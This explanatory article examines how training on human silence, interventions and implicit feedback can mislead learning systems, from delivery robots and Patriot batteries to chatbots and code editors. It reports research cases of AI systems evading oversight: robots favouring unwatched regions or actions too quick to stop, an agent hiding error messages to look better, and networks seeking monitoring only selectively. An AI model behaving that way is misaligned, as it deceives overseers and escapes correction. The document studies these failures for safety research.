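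RLIF penalises only the step just before an intervention, so it would penalise 50 of the 600 steps and give the other 550 the same reward as good driving. Reinforcement learning partly corrects this by passing the penalty back to earlier steps. If each step passes back 99% of the penalty, the turn into the garden still receives about 90% of it. However, the steps in between also receive part of the penalty, even if the robot was already steering back to the pavement.

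### How long people take

Most measurements of reaction delay come from automated driving. Takeover time is the time between a warning or hazard and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. With a 2.72-second delay, the 50 interventions in the example would leave about 1,360 mislabelled steps instead of 600.

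The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a request to take over, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |

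People tend to react more slowly when they have more time. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, so takeover times partly reflect how urgent drivers thought the situation was. A supervisor who sees a robot rolling onto a lawn may react more slowly than a driver heading for a crashed car.

A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. That is close to the 1.2 seconds in the example, but the manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The reviewers found no consensus on a takeover time that applies to all situations.

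Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants may have taken much longer to react than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In the meta-analysis, reaction times varied more where the average was longer. A developer who estimates when each error occurred by subtracting an average reaction time from the time of the correction will therefore get many of the estimates wrong.

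### Actions that finish first

Some actions are over before any driver could respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that issued takeover requests as they drifted out of their lane. One car gave an average of 0.56 seconds' notice and the other 0.47 seconds. Both are shorter than the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, so a driver who relied on the request would usually not have intervened by the time the car left its lane.

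In the likelihood-ratio notation, a short action lowers d, the probability that a watching supervisor corrects an unacceptable action in time. The table shows the effect for garden crossings of different lengths. The calculations are for a supervisor who always watches, would object to 90% of unacceptable crossings and 2% of acceptable ones given unlimited time, and has a median reaction time of three seconds. Reaction times follow a log-normal distribution with a spread parameter of 0.5, which has a long tail of slow responses. As before, one crossing in ten is unacceptable.

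| Length of crossing | Unacceptable crossings corrected in time | Likelihood ratio of a silence | Chance the crossing was unacceptable, after a silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1% | 1.01 | 9.9% |
| 2 s | 19% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| 4 s | 65% | 2.8 | 3.8% |
| 8 s | 88% | 8.0 | 1.4% |

A supervisor's silence can be good evidence about a slow crossing but almost worthless about a quick one, because the same supervisor has less time to react. If nobody could react in time, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and even a thousand repetitions provide no evidence.

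This also biases training towards speed. A robot can learn to avoid interventions by staying out of gardens, or by crossing them too fast for anyone to stop it. If crossing fast also delivers the parcel sooner, a reward for quick deliveries will favour the fast crossing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

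Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, as Hawley explained in a later essay for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, which is veto mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating protocol in Iraq was "largely automatic" and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

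Crews had little time to tell missiles from aircraft. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and only part of that time was available for a decision. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Failing to stop a real missile could be worse than shooting down an aircraft, since the MIT slides estimate that it could kill thousands of people.

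The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to engage, so this was not purely a failure of veto mode. But a decision made under such pressure is hard to distinguish from a default. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and reports that earlier tests had revealed the classification problems but operators' training did not cover them. If a developer had used the crews' decisions as labels for hostile targets, 2 of the 11 labels would have been wrong, and both would have repeated the system's mistake.

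Lack of time was only one cause. According to the Defense Science Board, others were poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and weak communication links between air-defence systems. The Board recommended more operator control, but this would make a crew's silence or approval more informative only if the crew also had the time and information to disagree.

### Finding the right step to blame

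Credit assignment means working out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to. TAMER, a method for training agents with human rewards and punishments, handles delay by spreading each piece of feedback over a window of recent steps. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, given how long people usually take to react. Suppose the supervisor's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. At ten steps a second, eight steps fall in that range, so each receives an eighth of the penalty from a correction. The last eight steps before the correction receive none, because the supervisor had not had time to react to them.

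Spreading late feedback over several steps makes more sense than blaming only the final one, though some steps that caused no problem may still get part of the blame. It doesn't help when the supervisor never sent a correction, because then there is no feedback to spread.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, extended TAMER so that trainers could object to an action before the robot took it. Their robot, Nexi, said the name of its next planned action, such as "left", while still performing the current one. The trainer had one pair of buttons for judging what the robot was doing and another for what it intended to do. The paper reported only a prototype, and comparative experiments had yet to be run. Announcing an action helps only if the announcement precedes the action by more than the trainer's reaction time. If a delivery robot announced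 each decision a tenth of a second ahead, its supervisor would not have time to object.

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses a simpler correction. In their driving experiments, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose this window mainly because the car planned its path 15 steps ahead, a span that usually lasted much longer than the expert's reaction time. In the garden example, the same window would correct all 600 mislabelled steps but also mark 150 acceptable ones as bad, three before each intervention. If the supervisor took 2.7 seconds to react, 12 bad steps before each intervention would still count as good. Spencer and colleagues report that a poorly chosen window gradually reduces EIL's performance to about that of HG-DAgger, which ignores uncorrected steps.

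### "Not yet" and "never"

If the robot learns while it is working, the software also has to allow for the possibility that a silent supervisor is about to intervene. Online advertisers have a similar problem, because someone who clicks on an advert may buy the product days later. Counting every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure would make recent adverts look worse than they are. In *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle addressed this by estimating both whether a purchase will happen and how long it will take.

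Let p be the probability that an action will eventually draw a correction, and let corrections arrive at a constant rate λ, so that the average delay is 1/λ. The probability of no correction after e seconds is:

P(silence so far) = (1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)

The first term covers actions the supervisor will never correct, and the second covers actions whose correction has not yet arrived. Dividing the second term by the total gives the probability that a correction is still coming. If p is 10% and the average delay is 1.2 seconds, this probability falls to 3.9% after 1.2 seconds and 0.6% after 3.6 seconds. Software that waits a few seconds before labelling a step will therefore avoid most premature approvals.

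A constant rate is a crude description of human reactions, since nobody can respond instantly, but a developer could substitute a measured distribution of reaction times. A bigger difficulty is that a step may go uncorrected because the supervisor had no time to stop an error, whereas a purchase that never happens is a failed sale. The depot's software trains overnight, when no more corrections are coming, so none of its uncorrected steps will ever be corrected. Chapelle's model can't separate the acceptable steps among them from the missed errors.

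### Simulated delay

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested delay with a simulated supervisor that intervened a fixed number of steps after the robot's behaviour became unacceptable. RLIF succeeded 62% of the time with no delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps. RIFT, which also penalises departures from an earlier policy, succeeded at least 99% of the time at every delay up to 64 steps. Much of RIFT's success probably comes from the earlier policy, which provides information about the task that late interventions can't distort.

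The simulation includes late corrections but not missed ones. If an attempt ended during the delay, the supervisor intervened on its last step, so unacceptable behaviour never went uncorrected because it ended too quickly.

In another test, the supervisor missed needed interventions at random. Even when it missed 99% of them, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues explain that random misses only shrink the average penalty. If the supervisor misses half the time, the penalty for an unacceptable step averages 0.5 instead of 1, which is still more than the penalty for an acceptable step. A shortage of time shrinks some penalties more than others. It can remove almost all of the penalty for a one-second garden crossing while leaving the penalty for an eight-second crossing nearly intact.

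### When no single step is to blame

All these remedies assume that the supervisor reacted to something the robot did at a particular time. The *Q-OIL* experiment casts doubt on this assumption. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in when progress had stalled, not when the robot's immediate action was poor.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model interventions using the robot's recent behaviour. Their model compares the estimated value of the robot's current situation with the estimated value k steps earlier. If the value has improved by less than a threshold, the person intervenes with one probability, and otherwise with another.

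Suppose the delivery robot spends 20 seconds edging back and forth behind a parked van before the supervisor takes over. Each of its 200 movements may be reasonable by itself, and the fault is that together they achieved nothing. RLIF would penalise the last movement, which might have freed the robot. EIL would mark the last 15 as bad and the other 185 as good enough. Measuring the supervisor's reaction time wouldn't fix the labels, because most of the delay was patience, which varies with the task and the person.

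In another test, four people supervised robots learning two simulated tasks with six methods. RLIF failed to learn within the available 8,000 or 12,000 steps. Its step-by-step penalties may not have caused the failure, because a method without such penalties failed too, and both might have succeeded with more training.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The six methods ranked in the same order as with real people when the simulated supervisors reacted to stalled progress. When they reacted to poor individual actions instead, the order changed and HG-DAgger looked better than it had with real people. With only six methods and four people, the exact match may be partly luck. But much of the evidence for RLIF and RIFT comes from simulated supervisors that judge individual actions, so those results may not hold for human supervisors.

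Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives a bonus to the steps a person takes while in control, and prevents the bonus from passing back to the steps before the intervention, when the robot was getting stuck. It doesn't label silences, and uncorrected steps earn only the ordinary reward for completing the task. With real people supervising, Q-OIL outperformed the other methods in simulation and on physical robots. But if the delivery robot's task reward counts only parcels delivered, a garden crossing that was too quick for the supervisor to stop would still earn the full reward.

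## What does a system learn when only some of its behaviour is watched?

A supervisor in charge of several robots can't watch all of them at once, so some behaviour always goes unseen. What a robot learns depends on which behaviour the supervisor misses. If the supervisor mostly watches the places where the robot behaves well, a robot trained to avoid corrections can learn to spend its time where it behaves badly.

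### Random and non-random gaps

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what causes them. At the depot, the missing value is the verdict the supervisor would have reached on an action if they had watched it. Suppose for now that the log records when the supervisor was watching. The gaps can then be of three kinds:

- **Missing completely at random.** A lottery decides which moments the supervisor watches, so the unwatched actions are a random sample of all actions.
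- **Missing at random.** The supervisor watches busy streets more than quiet ones, but picks moments at random within each street. As Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, watched and unwatched cases may differ here, but other recorded information (the street) fully accounts for the difference.
- **Missing not at random.** The supervisor turns to the camera when the robot seems about to do something odd. Watched actions are then worse than unwatched ones even on the same street.

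Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions on one street, and 100 of them are unacceptable. The supervisor decides when to watch by hunch, and sees 80 of the unacceptable actions and 180 of the other 900. About 31% of the watched actions are unacceptable, compared with under 3% of the unwatched ones. A developer who applied the 31% to the whole street would get about three times the true rate of 10%. The developer would instead underestimate the rate if the supervisor looked away during stretches that seemed easy and the robot made most of its mistakes there.

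The gaps in a supervisor's watching are usually not random, because supervisors decide when to watch using clues the log doesn't contain, such as a child with a ball near a gate or the memory of yesterday's complaint. The better they are at guessing where trouble will occur, the less the watched actions resemble the unwatched ones.

Most logs record the supervisor's corrections but not when the supervisor was watching, so they contain some verdicts of "unacceptable" but none of "acceptable". Whether a verdict is missing then depends on what it would have been, even if the supervisor watches at random times.

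*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies this problem in records of sequential decisions, such as a course of medical treatment. Patients who are getting worse are more likely to skip questionnaires, so the average recorded outcome of a treatment can be wrong even for patients who started in the same condition. The paper recovers the true average by using a later measurement, such as a lab result, that depends on how the patient fared but not on whether they filled in the form. At the depot, a flattened flowerbed found on the robot's next visit might serve the same purpose.

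However, the method requires every outcome to have some chance of being recorded in every situation. This condition isn't met on a street the supervisor never watches, or when the log can't record approval.

### The bail problem

The best-known example of selective data comes from bail decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) considers how to test whether an algorithm could make these decisions better than a judge. We find out whether defendants come back for their court date only if the judge releases them. The released defendants aren't a random sample, because the judge chose them.

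Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. The judge can see that 600 have family in the courtroom, and releases only those. Of the 600, 10% fail to return, but 40% of the other 400 would have failed to return if released. An algorithm trained on the court's records would predict a 10% failure rate for anyone with the same file. If the court released all 1,000, about 220 would fail to return instead of the predicted 100. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring a judge's private information makes both the predictions and the tests of those predictions unreliable.

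A developer can't assume that the detained defendants were riskier, because judges also make mistakes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were a signal. A depot supervisor may likewise suspect a street that has no more trouble than any other.

Standard corrections for selection assume that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when an expert selects the cases by trying to predict the label. For example, some defendants are ineligible for bail, so there can be no data on how they behave after release. The paper proposes using the experts' knowledge to fill in some of the missing data. Other methods estimate the unknown outcomes statistically, but *Confronting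 Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that they all depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

This problem is worse at the depot. An analyst can tell from a court's records which defendants the judge detained, and therefore which outcomes are missing, but can't tell from the robot's log which actions went unwatched. Treating every silence as approval is like recording every detained defendant as someone who would have returned to court.

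### Two regions

Suppose the robot works in two parts of town. Region A is the high street, where the supervisor watches 90% of actions and 5% of all actions are unacceptable. Region B is an estate with unfenced lawns, where the supervisor watches 10% of actions and 30% of all actions are unacceptable. When watching, the supervisor corrects 90% of unacceptable actions (d = 0.9) and never corrects an acceptable one.

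The correction rate is the probability of watching, times d, times the share of unacceptable actions. In A this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.05%. In B it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions watched | 90% | 10% |
| Actions that are unacceptable | 5% | 30% |
| Actions corrected | 4.05% | 2.7% |
| Detection rate | 81% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a silence | 5.3 | 1.1 |
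| Chance an uncorrected action was unacceptable | 1% | 28% |

A robot that learns to minimise corrections, and can choose where it works, will move from A to B. It will then receive a third fewer corrections, although its behaviour will be six times worse. If the company measures progress by counting interventions, the robot will seem to have improved.

The value of d doesn't affect the robot's choice, because it scales both correction rates equally. B stops being the better choice once the supervisor watches more than 15% of actions in B. The robot could also reduce its corrections by behaving better in A, but A would have fewer corrections than B only if the robot's share of unacceptable actions in A fell below 3.3%.

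A robot whose dispatcher sets its routes can't move to B by itself, but it can still learn bad behaviour there. Software that imitates uncorrected behaviour would copy 973 of every 1,000 actions in B, and 273 of those would be unacceptable.

In this example the supervisor picks moments at random within each region, so a developer who knew both watching probabilities could recover the true error rates by reweighting the corrections. If the supervisor chose moments in B by hunch instead, the average watching probability there would not be enough to recover B's error rate.

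### Separating "no reward" from "reward not observed"

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each new situation depends only on the previous situation and the system's action. The standard MDP assumes that the system sees every reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues drop that assumption in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

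In a monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, the environment still produces a reward for every action, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the system sees it. The system receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed". Its goal is still to maximise the total reward, including rewards it can't see. The monitor can change over time and respond to the system's actions, so a robot might be able to ask for supervision, perhaps with a penalty for asking.

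Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is just as bad as it would have been with the owner at home, but the robot gets no feedback, written ⊥. A reward of zero would mean that the spill didn't matter, whereas ⊥ doesn't indicate whether it did. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a follow-up paper, distinguishes this from tasks where rewards are rare. In a game that awards points only at the end, for example, the player still sees a reward of zero for every earlier move.

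Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine squares. The system earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and in the harder versions it lost 10 for entering a penalty square. It also lost 0.2 points for each step on which it was monitored. In two versions the system could ask for monitoring directly, and in the third it had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off.

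| Treatment of an unobserved reward | What the system learned |
|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Crossed penalty squares unmonitored, and sought monitoring to collect the goal's reward |
| Discard the step | Kept asking for monitoring; in the button version, moved at random when monitoring was off |
| Fill in the average reward seen earlier for that action in that square | Learned the best behaviour in all three versions |

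RLIF also counts uncorrected steps as zero, and HG-DAgger discards them. The experiment used a tiny grid and tested neither method, but the results show that both ways of handling these steps can go wrong even when the observed rewards are perfectly accurate.

A system can come to behave differently when watched, without anyone intending it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, found a related pattern when they trained neural networks on a simulated plant-watering task. A network that discarded unobserved rewards learned to ask for monitoring only when it was watering plants, while one that estimated the missing rewards learned to water well without asking for monitoring.

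### Rewards that nobody ever sees

A system can fill in a missing reward from earlier observations only if it sometimes sees that reward. If the supervisor never watches the estate, the robot can't tell whether its residents mind having their lawns crossed. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, propose treating any reward the system has never observed as the lowest possible. Their algorithm spends some episodes trying to observe such rewards and the rest doing the task under that assumption.

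The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 simulated benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other five. Learning takes longer when rewards are rarely observed. The researchers' upper limit on the number of poor decisions grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. If ρ falls from 10% to 1%, the limit rises tenfold.

Assuming the worst would keep the delivery robot off unwatched lawns, but also off unwatched pavements, so customers on those streets might never get their parcels.

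Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a less drastic approach, in which a neural network estimates unseen rewards from similar situations. They monitored only the left half of a simulated room. The robot learned to water plants about equally well in both halves, and its reward estimates were equally accurate in both. Then they added cacti to the right half only, with a one-point penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants in that half, even though its input represented them differently.

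To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of the models and trained the robot to do well on whichever gave it the lowest score. The robot then watered one unfamiliar type of plant about a fifth as often as before, while watering familiar plants slightly more. This works when the models give different scores for unfamiliar things. If a private lawn looks just like a public verge, the models may all give the same wrong score.

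These methods require knowing which rewards are missing, so the depot would have to record when its supervisor was watching. They also assume that the monitor either reports the true reward or hides it. A supervisor who is watching but misses one unacceptable action in ten violates this assumption, because each miss would go into the log as a genuine approval.

### Looking better than it is

A supervisor may watch an action and still see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare two pieces of behaviour, and the system learns a reward that explains their choices. They give explicit feedback, unlike a silent supervisor, but they too can respond only to what they see.

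In the researchers' model, a person sees observations o(s) of a sequence of events s and forms a belief about what really happened. B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability they give to each possible sequence s′, and G(s′) is that sequence's true value. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns to maximise the apparent value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while a person reads its log. The agent can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the outcomes have these values:

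- Successful installation: 6
- Failure with a visible error: −3
- Failure with a hidden error: −4
- No attempt: 0

Installing openly is worth 1.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 1. But a hidden failure leaves nothing in the log about the installation, so the person may believe that the agent never tried. If they suspect a hidden failure with probability p, this log appears to be worth −4p, and hiding errors appears to be worth 3 − 2p on average. That is more than 1.5 whenever p is below 75%, so training favours hiding errors below that level of suspicion.

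Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a policy looks better because people overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail to prove that it did the work, even though the person would rather not read that detail.

They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, but not that the system intends to deceive anyone. A delivery robot could learn to cut corners in the camera's blind spot simply because those trips look clean.

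Including the person's limited view in the training model can't always recover the true objective, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the person's beliefs. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, and the person considers the two cases equally likely. Their choices then depend only on the average value of the two cases. They would make the same choices if both cases were worth 6 as they would if the installation were worth 2 with an agent that wouldn't have hidden an error and 10 with one that would. A system that learned the second pair of values would have a reason to hide errors.

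More generally, the comparisons determine the objective only if every change to the rewards that affects how behaviours rank also changes how good some observation looks to the person. Lang and colleagues write B as a matrix to state this condition exactly. The objective is known up to a constant if every non-zero value function that the rewards could produce has a non-zero average, under the person's beliefs, for at least one observation.

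The researchers tested the remedy on four versions of their software examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the comparisons did not determine the objective. They also did not determine it in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

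### Watching where the risk is

A supervisor can't watch everything, and often should watch some places more than others. In the two-region example, the problem is that the supervisor concentrates on the safer region. The table shows what happens if the supervisor divides the same total attention differently, with an equal number of actions in each region.

| Watched in A | Watched in B | Corrections in A | Corrections in B | Share of all unacceptable actions corrected |
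|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4.05% | 2.7% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.25% | 13.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.45% | 24.3% | 71% |

Watching mostly B catches the most errors. It also gives a robot that avoids corrections a reason to work in A, where it behaves better. Good hunches about which actions to watch also help the supervisor catch more errors. On the street where the supervisor watched 80 of the 100 unacceptable actions, a silence has a likelihood ratio of 3.6. If the supervisor had watched the same number of actions at random, the ratio would be 1.3.

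However, the supervisor has to know where the risk is. If they judge by past corrections, A looks more dangerous than B (4.05% against 2.7%), so they have a reason to keep watching the wrong region. Complaints from residents or random audits could reveal the mistake.

Selective monitoring does little harm when unwatched behaviour resembles watched behaviour in the ways that matter, as it did before the cacti arrived. It is also fairly safe if mistakes in the unwatched places do little damage and the robot can't shift more of its work there. If neither condition holds, the developer can at least record when the supervisor was watching and leave silences from unwatched periods out of the training data. The software will then no longer count every unseen crossing of the estate's lawns as good driving, though this won't teach the robot to stay off them.

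## What does a user's silence mean to a language model trained on its conversations?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot answers in a confident, well-written paragraph that the rice keeps for two weeks, which is far too long. The user then asks for a curry recipe. A developer who trains the chatbot on its past conversations has to decide what the request for a recipe implies about the answer on rice.

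Unlike the depot supervisor, a language model's user has no duty to correct anything and may not know enough to do so. But users do react to answers by rephrasing the question, editing the text, accepting a suggestion, leaving, or moving on to something else. Researchers call these reactions implicit feedback, which is attractive as training data because users produce huge amounts of it without being asked.

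### Replies, hearts and departures

Developers disagree on how to label an answer the user doesn't comment on. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from the chatbot BlenderBot to train a classifier that scores replies. In one version, they labelled a reply good if the user wrote back, whatever they wrote, and bad if the user left. This method would label the rice answer good because the user went on to request a curry recipe, but it would label a correct answer bad if a satisfied user then closed the window.

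The chatbot then drafted 20 replies at a time and sent the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers liked the chosen replies no better than the original chatbot's. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may have provoked users into responding one more time.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) treated silence as a negative label. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a message, and the researchers labelled each message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so nearly all were labelled 0, including many good answers. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

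### A game in which moving on means "yes"

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul et al., 2024) explicitly treats moving on as approval. In the study, a model plays a game with a human partner. Both see the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that might look like a bat to one person and a spaceship to another. Only the human knows which three to five are targets. The human describes the targets in writing, usually over several messages, and the model selects or deselects shapes after each one. They win when the model has selected every target and nothing else, and lose if that takes more than 20 turns.

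After each round of games, the researchers gave the transcripts to the original version of the same model and asked it whether the message after each move was positive or negative feedback. They never asked players to rate the model. Their prompt to the model lists typical signs of positive feedback, such as the words "good" and "yes", or players who "simply move on to the next stage". It also asks the model to lean towards "negative" if a message sounds neutral. In the most successful version, the researchers retrained the model to imitate only the moves labelled positive. The last move of each game got no label, because no message followed it.

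Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. To check whether players had just become better at describing shapes, the researchers brought back the original model in the last round, and it won only 33% of its games. People also judged a sample of moves, and when the model had labelled a move positive, they rated the player as satisfied or neutral over 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model can learn from how people react. But because "neutral" counted as agreement, the 90% doesn't show how often moving on meant approval.

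The game suits this assumption unusually well. The player knows the right answer, sees every selection, and can't win while a wrong shape stays selected. A player who describes the next shape before fixing a mistake must still correct it later to win. In the likelihood-ratio notation, w and d are both close to 1.

The person asking about rice, by contrast, doesn't know the answer, and nothing in the conversation stops them from moving on if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may be more complex and further apart in tasks such as answering questions.

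### How often users object

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked only for explicit reactions. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of 223 conversations with recent chatbots. Only 9 were praise. In the rest, users rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something that was missing. The researchers note that correcting a chatbot can help users get what they want, whereas thanking it is less useful. These users look punishment-focused, in Loftin and colleagues' terms, so their silence would be good evidence of approval if they objected to most errors.

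Older data suggest that users let most errors pass. A sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 contained 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback. Even if each case responded to a different error, users let 37 errors (77%) pass. If they never complained about a correct reply, silence was about 1.3 times as likely after a correct reply as after an error (a likelihood ratio of 48/37). Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback more than twice as often in the newer conversations, so users may now object to more errors. But nobody had marked the errors in those conversations, so we can't calculate a ratio for them. For the same reason, the researchers left out a category from earlier work called "Ignore and Continue", in which the user passes over a mistake.

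Even explicit feedback can mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that much of the praise in one dataset came from users encouraging a chatbot to break its safety rules. They also trained two models to favour answers users had praised and avoid those users had criticised. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the stronger model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one dataset and to 24.3 with another, while the weaker model improved.

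Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) respond in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the part of a database command that limits which accounts it deletes. A large model asked to improve these answers fixed 86.3% of the errors by itself and 95.6% with simulated user feedback. A small model fixed 42.7% by itself and 77.9% with feedback. Feedback is therefore most valuable for errors the model can't find alone, which are likely to remain if the user says nothing.

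A newer method does without labels. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely each word of its previous answer would have been. The training signal for a word is:

A = log P(word, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(word, given the conversation)

If the user complains that they asked for only "yes" or "no", training makes the superfluous words less likely. After an unrelated message, the training signal is usually close to zero, which is about right for a silence that carries little information. But in some of the reported examples it was slightly positive, particularly for words the model had been unsure about.

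Suppose the chatbot gave "two weeks" a probability of 50%, and seeing the request for a curry recipe raises this to 52%. The signal is about +0.04, which is negligible by itself, but over millions of conversations a bias like this could make a chatbot more confident about claims that nobody checked. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped conversations in which the user left without sending a second message, so the model learned nothing from those departures.

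### Unedited text and accepted code

Writing assistants can learn from what users change. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, score a draft by how much the user edits it, so an unedited draft gets the best possible score. Their software writes each draft using a guess about the user's preferences, such as "bullet points, brief". If the user makes few or no edits, it saves the guess to use on similar documents. Otherwise, it uses a language model to infer what preference would explain the edits.

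An assistant that learned this way needed 31% less editing on summaries and 73% less on emails than one that learned nothing. But the user in these tests was simulated by GPT-4, which checked every draft against a stated preference. Its silence was good evidence about style but not about accuracy. A summary with an invented fact could pass unedited if its bullet points fit the preferred style.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways of training on edits, and silence has a different effect in each. If the model learns from comparisons between the draft and the edited version, an unedited draft teaches it nothing, because the two are identical. If it is trained to imitate the final text, it learns to reproduce the whole draft. If it is trained to minimise the amount of editing, the draft gets a perfect score. The researchers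 prove that the best choice depends on the user and the data, and get better results by combining all three.

Code editors often count silence as rejection. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains a model that suggests code as a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, one that the programmer sees but doesn't accept earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

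0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. With a more complicated reward based on the same idea, Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system with a time limit. If the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, or makes another edit, the software records a rejection. It therefore records one even if the programmer was carefully checking the suggestion for 11 seconds or was looking elsewhere. Some recommender systems address the second problem by estimating whether the user saw an item.

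Counting silence as rejection at least avoids rewarding code that nobody looked at. But programmers can press Tab because a suggestion looks right, before they have run it, and some users approve even dangerous commands by reflex, so a keypress can be weak evidence that the user has checked what they accepted.

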